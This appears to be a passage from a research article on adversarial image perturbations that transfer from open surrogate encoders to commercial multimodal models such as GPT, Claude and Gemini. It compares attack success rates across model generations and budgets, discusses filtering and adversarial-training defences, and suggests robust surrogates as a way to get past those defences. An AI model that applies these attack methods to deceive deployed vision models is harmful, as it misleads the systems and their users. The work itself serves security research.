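$$\Delta \approx \|g_T\| \, \|\delta\| \cos\theta$$

Here $g_T$ is the target's gradient, whose length measures how sensitive the target is to pixel changes, and $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and that gradient. All three explanations of transfer are about the angle. But a large encoder could also be harder to mislead because it is less sensitive in general, even to perturbations computed on the encoder itself. A fair test of the explanations therefore has to compare transferred attacks with direct attacks on the same target.

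Convergence might seem to predict that transfer gets easier as targets grow. That doesn't follow if small encoders lack the capacity to learn everything that large ones share. To extend the earlier model of shared and private gradients, suppose that all encoders share a coarse direction $u$, and that large encoders also share a finer direction $w$. A small surrogate and a large target then have

$$g_S = \sqrt{s}\,u + \sqrt{1-s}\,v_S \qquad\quad g_T = \sqrt{a}\,u + \sqrt{b}\,w + \sqrt{1-a-b}\,v_T$$

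where $v_S$ and $v_T$ are the private directions. The cosine between the two gradients is $\sqrt{sa}$. Between two large encoders with the same $a$ and $b$, it is $a+b$. The table uses $s = 0.1$, so two small encoders have a cosine of 0.10.

| What happens as encoders grow | $a$ | $b$ | Small surrogate, large target | Large surrogate, large target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part grows most | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
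| Coarse part stays the same | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fine part displaces coarse part | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

In every row, large encoders are three times as similar to each other as small ones are, yet transfer from a small surrogate can rise, stay the same or fall. Even if it rises, it can't exceed $\sqrt{s}$, or about 0.32. So the convergence explanation firmly predicts only that transfer between large encoders should increase.

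If shared training methods explain transfer, the target's size shouldn't matter much in itself. An attack should keep working on larger targets trained the same way, and weaken when the developer changes the target's training objective or data, even if the target stays the same size.

The optimisation explanation doesn't predict a particular trend with size. It implies that an old attack can fail on a new target even when the two encoders share something a better attack could exploit. Better attacks should therefore recover some, but not all, of any drop in transfer success, because averaging can't exploit what the encoders don't share.

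| Change | Convergence | Shared training | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target grows, surrogate stays small | Could go either way | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Target and surrogate both grow | Transfer rises | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Target's training changes, size doesn't | Little change | Transfer falls | Transfer may fall |
| Attack improves | Matters less as encoders converge | Helps if fragile features still overlap | Makes up part of any fall |

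### One attack on successive commercial models

Li and colleagues presented M-Attack at NeurIPS 2025, with success rates above 90% on three OpenAI models. Zhao and colleagues later ran M-Attack and their own M-Attack-V2 on newer models. The table combines both sets of results, in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
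| GPT-4o | 95 | 99 | 40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | – | – |
| o1 | 94 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 37 | 67 | 11 |
| Claude 4.0 | 8 | 30 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 97 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 35 |

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are abrupt. GPT-5 was at least as easy to mislead as GPT-4o, so the whole drop in attack success came between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Claude became harder to mislead with version 4.0 and then much easier. If the encoders grew steadily and their size controlled transfer, we would expect the changes to be smoother and to go in the same direction at each company.

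Attack success rates on Google's models hardly changed. M-Attack seems to do somewhat better on Gemini 3.8 Flash than on Gemini 2.0, but larger tests with 1,000 images found success rates of 76% on the older model and 72% on the newer one. The same kind of test confirms that success rates fell on OpenAI's models, from 87% on GPT-4o to 28% on Astra.

Results at smaller budgets show how much harder attacks have become. The table gives M-Attack's success rates in per cent, as reported by Li and colleagues for the older models and by Zhao and colleagues for the newer ones.

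| Target | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 23 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 | 46 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 47 | 88 |

If we interpolate between the first two columns, M-Attack would reach 40% on GPT-4o with a budget of about 5. On Astra it needs a budget of 16, roughly three times as much. The two Gemini models respond almost identically at the lower budgets.

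M-Attack's success rate fell 58 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Astra, and a better attack, M-Attack-V2, recovers 20 of them. Adding DINOv2 and a small multimodal model to M-Attack-V2's surrogates raises its success rate on Astra to 73%, which recovers more than half of the drop. This fits the optimisation explanation, although the other two explanations could also be consistent with it. M-Attack-V2's success rate also fell 40 points between the same two models, so better optimisation hasn't cancelled out whatever OpenAI changed.

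Results for other attacks only partly match those for M-Attack. FOA-Attack, another ensemble attack, fell from 94% on GPT-5 to 36% on Astra in the 1,000-pair test. AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, scored 42% on GPT-4o, 6% on GPT-5 and 28% on Astra. That sequence is hard to interpret because the experimental set-up also changed between the tests.

### What else changed between generations

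The comparison across generations isn't controlled, and several differences besides encoder size could have affected the results:

- GPT-4o judged the attacks on the older models, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those on the newer ones.
- Zhao and colleagues queried the earlier models in their paper with randomness turned off and the newer ones with the default settings.
- The models come from different product tiers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, belongs to a lighter tier than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the later model's encoder may not even be larger.
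- The companies may have changed the encoder's architecture, objective, training data or patch size, or stopped using a separate encoder.
- They may also resize images differently, or filter them before the model processes them.

The change of judge can't be the main cause. A stricter judge would have lowered every model's score, but Claude's rose. The keywords that people wrote for each intended picture give a similar result. M-Attack got at least one keyword into 82% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 89% of GPT-5's, but only 51% of Astra's.

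Reasoning doesn't seem to matter much either. Li and colleagues found similar success rates on Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning (35% and 37%), and suggest that this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the model has processed the image. On GPT-5, M-Attack's success rate fell only from 98% at low reasoning effort to 93% at high. Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture. It sometimes identified the centre of the image as odd and inspected it, but still described something close to the picture the attacker intended. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images.

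Filtering is a more plausible cause of the fall at OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and much of the perturbation with it. On GPT-4o, a mild version cut M-Attack's success rate to 43% and M-Attack-V2's to 72%. Without the defence, the rates on Astra were close to these, at 40% and 60%. A stronger version, which nearly regenerates the image, cut the GPT-4o rates to 4% and 7%. JPEG compression had little effect.

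This means that a change to how the model receives images could produce a fall of this size even if the encoder stayed the same, though it doesn't show that OpenAI uses such a filter. An encoder less sensitive to fine noise might have a similar effect. So we can't treat the lower rate on GPT-6 as evidence that its encoder has diverged from public ones.

The rise at Anthropic must have another cause, and the choice of surrogate may help explain it. Li and colleagues removed each of M-Attack's three surrogates in turn, and the table gives the resulting success rates in per cent.

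| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |

The attack on Claude 3.5 depended almost entirely on the surrogate encoder with 32-pixel patches, and Claude 3.7 was also most vulnerable to surrogates of that kind. If Anthropic has since changed its encoder or its resizing so that surrogates with smaller patches also work, the success rate could have jumped without the encoder getting larger. Repeating this test on Sonnet 5.5 would show whether attacks still depend on ViT-B/32.

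### Does a larger surrogate help?

In the same table, removing ViT-g/14 weakens the attack most on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. This might mean that attacks need a large surrogate, since ViT-g/14 is by far the largest of the three. But it is also the only one with 14-pixel patches, and Li and colleagues attribute its contribution to the finer detail that small patches capture.

Later results favour their interpretation, or at least count against size as the explanation. When Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of encoders, attacks built on two base-size encoders with 16-pixel patches worked as well against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as attacks built on two much larger encoders with 14-pixel patches. If larger public encoders had converged with the commercial ones, the larger pair should have had an advantage.

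DINOv2 allows a cleaner comparison because its small, base and large versions all use 14-pixel patches. Zhao and colleagues used each of ten open encoders to perturb 1,000 images, then scored how well the perturbations transferred to the embeddings of the other nine. They left out M-Attack-V2's crop averaging and extra images, so the scores reflect the encoders more than refinements to the attack.

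The average score over the seven targets outside the DINOv2 family was 0.36 for the small surrogate, 0.35 for the base one and 0.31 for the large one. The large surrogate also did slightly worse than the others on the three largest of those targets. Convergence predicts the opposite for large surrogates.

The CLIP surrogates show no clear pattern. Of those trained on the public LAION dataset, the large version scored 0.39 on average, and the two base versions scored 0.37 and 0.40. Of OpenAI's versions, the large one scored 0.30 and the base ones 0.34 and 0.36. The larger encoders also have smaller patches, so size isn't the only difference.

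### Small surrogates against larger targets

The table gives the same experiment's scores with the three versions of DINOv2 as targets, which can show what happens as the target grows. The first two rows are averages calculated from the paper's results for individual CLIP surrogates.

| Surrogate | DINOv2 small | DINOv2 base | DINOv2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four base-size CLIP encoders | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
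| Two large CLIP encoders | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Encoder from BLIP-2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2 small | – | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.33 | – | 0.51 |
| DINOv2 large | 0.12 | 0.32 | – |

Transfer from the four base-size CLIP encoders falls by about half as the target grows, and it falls for each of them. Transfer from the large CLIP encoders stays about the same. Transfer from BLIP-2's encoder, which is larger still, rises.

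This is close to what the convergence explanation predicts if small encoders lack the capacity to follow large ones. Differences in how the three targets measure similarity would not easily explain it, because the ranking of the surrogates also reverses. The base-size CLIP encoders do best of the three groups on the small target and worst on the large one. A difference in scale between targets could produce the fall along the first row, since a score of 0.2 may mean more on one target than on another, but it would not reverse the ranking.

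Patch size doesn't obviously explain the reversal either. Unlike the base-size CLIP encoders, the large ones share DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, but that should help them on all three targets.

However, the result rests on one family of targets and only three large surrogates, and one of the large CLIP encoders does no better on DINOv2 large than the average base-size one. The scores are also low compared with those inside the DINOv2 family. Attacks from even the small DINOv2 transfer to the large one better than attacks from BLIP-2's much bigger encoder do (0.38 compared with 0.26), so shared training seems to matter more than size here.

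Within the DINOv2 family, attacks transfer better from small to large than from large to small. Attacks made on DINOv2 small score 0.38 on DINOv2 large, while attacks made on the large model score only 0.12 on the small one. This is possibly because the large encoder responds to fine patterns that the small one has never learned, so an attack on the large encoder uses much of its budget on changes that don't affect the small one. This asymmetry would help an attacker who has only small surrogates.

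A better test would use the same small surrogate to attack every size in a family with a wide range of sizes, such as SigLIP 2 or the OpenVision encoders. It would then repeat the attacks from a large surrogate with the same patch size. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target would show whether transfer falls because the encoders agree less or because the target is more robust in general.

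### Are larger encoders harder to perturb?

There is some evidence that larger encoders are harder to mislead, though the effect looks modest. At each step, Huang and colleagues' X-Transfer attack tends to select the surrogate encoders that its current pattern misleads least, so the encoders it selects most often are the hardest to mislead. In a pool of 64, the ten selected most often were mostly vision transformers, including versions of ViT-H/14 trained on very large datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger encoders trained on more data generalise better and so are harder to mislead with a universal pattern.

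Size and training data vary together in that pool, so we can't tell from the choices which one matters. The differences between encoders also can't matter much to the attack, since favouring the hardest surrogates gave an average success rate of 69.2% on other CLIP encoders, compared with 66.9% for random selection.

Direct attacks also suggest that larger encoders are only slightly more robust. When Mei and colleagues attacked each model's own encoder, the caption score fell by 93% for mPLUG-Owl2 and by 86% for Qwen-VL, whose encoder is much larger. The two encoders also differ in ways other than size, and a perturbation budget below 16 might have produced a larger gap between them.

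Size alone does little to protect a model from an attacker who can inspect it. If a larger commercial model resists a transferred attack, the reason is more likely to be that the perturbation doesn't match what the model's encoder responds to, or that something removes the perturbation before it reaches the encoder.

### Changing an encoder's training but not its size

Adversarial training can change how well an attack works even when the encoder's size stays fixed. Mei and colleagues compared three versions of CLIP ViT-L/14: OpenAI's original and two descendants, TeCoA and FARE, adversarially trained with a budget of 4. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's caption scores with each version as its encoder, after an untargeted attack with a budget of 8. Lower scores again mean a more successful attack.

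| Surrogate | Target: CLIP | Target: TeCoA | Target: FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

(As in the earlier table of caption scores, the first row comes from a different set of images.)

Perturbations computed on the original CLIP have almost no effect on the two robust encoders trained from its weights. All three encoders have the same architecture and size, so transfer can disappear even when neither changes, as the shared-training explanation predicts. This case is extreme because adversarial training teaches an encoder to resist this kind of perturbation. An ordinary change of data or objective may reduce transfer much less.

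FARE is particularly hard to reconcile with the simple version of convergence. It was designed to replace CLIP in existing multimodal models without retraining them, and LLaVA-1.5 still writes good captions with it. It must therefore place ordinary photographs close to where CLIP places them. In this it is rather like target $h$ in the armchair example, which matched the surrogate on photographs but not on the perturbed image.

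Attacks transfer much better in the other direction. Attacks computed on FARE reduce the score with the original CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues found that attacks on FARE moved CLIP's patch features a long way, while attacks on CLIP barely moved FARE's. Their explanation, which is close to Springer and colleagues', is that an attack on an ordinary encoder can rely on that encoder's own fragile features.

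Testing an encoder only with one attack computed directly on it can make it look more robust than it is. In the table, FARE scores 48.6 under attacks computed on FARE itself but only 25.1 under attacks computed on TeCoA. The direct attack evidently missed much stronger perturbations within the same budget.

If commercial developers adopted adversarial training, attacks from ordinary public encoders would probably become much less effective, whatever the size of the target. But attackers could switch to robust public surrogates, whose attacks can transfer to larger encoders with different training. MiniGPT-4, which uses BLIP-2's encoder, has a caption score of 96.7 without an attack. Attacks from ordinary CLIP reduced it to 55.2, and attacks from FARE, a robust surrogate, reduced it to 8.9.

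Developers also have reasons not to adopt adversarially trained encoders. Replacing CLIP with FARE lowers LLaVA-1.5's score on unmodified images by 11%, and replacing it with TeCoA lowers the score by 24%. OpenFlamingo's score falls by 7% with FARE and 16% with TeCoA. The protection is also weaker against some kinds of change. Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained CLIP encoders were more vulnerable to visible patches, and to perturbations with a limit on their total size, than to perturbations with a limit on each pixel.

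Changes to the training data may also weaken transfer unintentionally. Huang and colleagues report that their universal patterns resemble the surrogates' training images. CLIP encoders trained on satellite photographs produced patterns that looked like satellite photographs. If a commercial developer trains an encoder on data unlike the web images used for public CLIP models, perturbations computed on those models may contain fewer of the patterns that the new encoder uses.

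Robust surrogates could help explain the GPT-6 result. If its encoder has had something like adversarial training, replacing M-Attack-V2's surrogates with robust versions of the same size should raise the success rate sharply on GPT-6 and much less on Gemini. A filter could produce a similar pattern, though, because perturbations made with robust surrogates might also survive filtering better. Researchers could check for this by attacking an open model with both sets of surrogates, with and without DiffPure as a filter.
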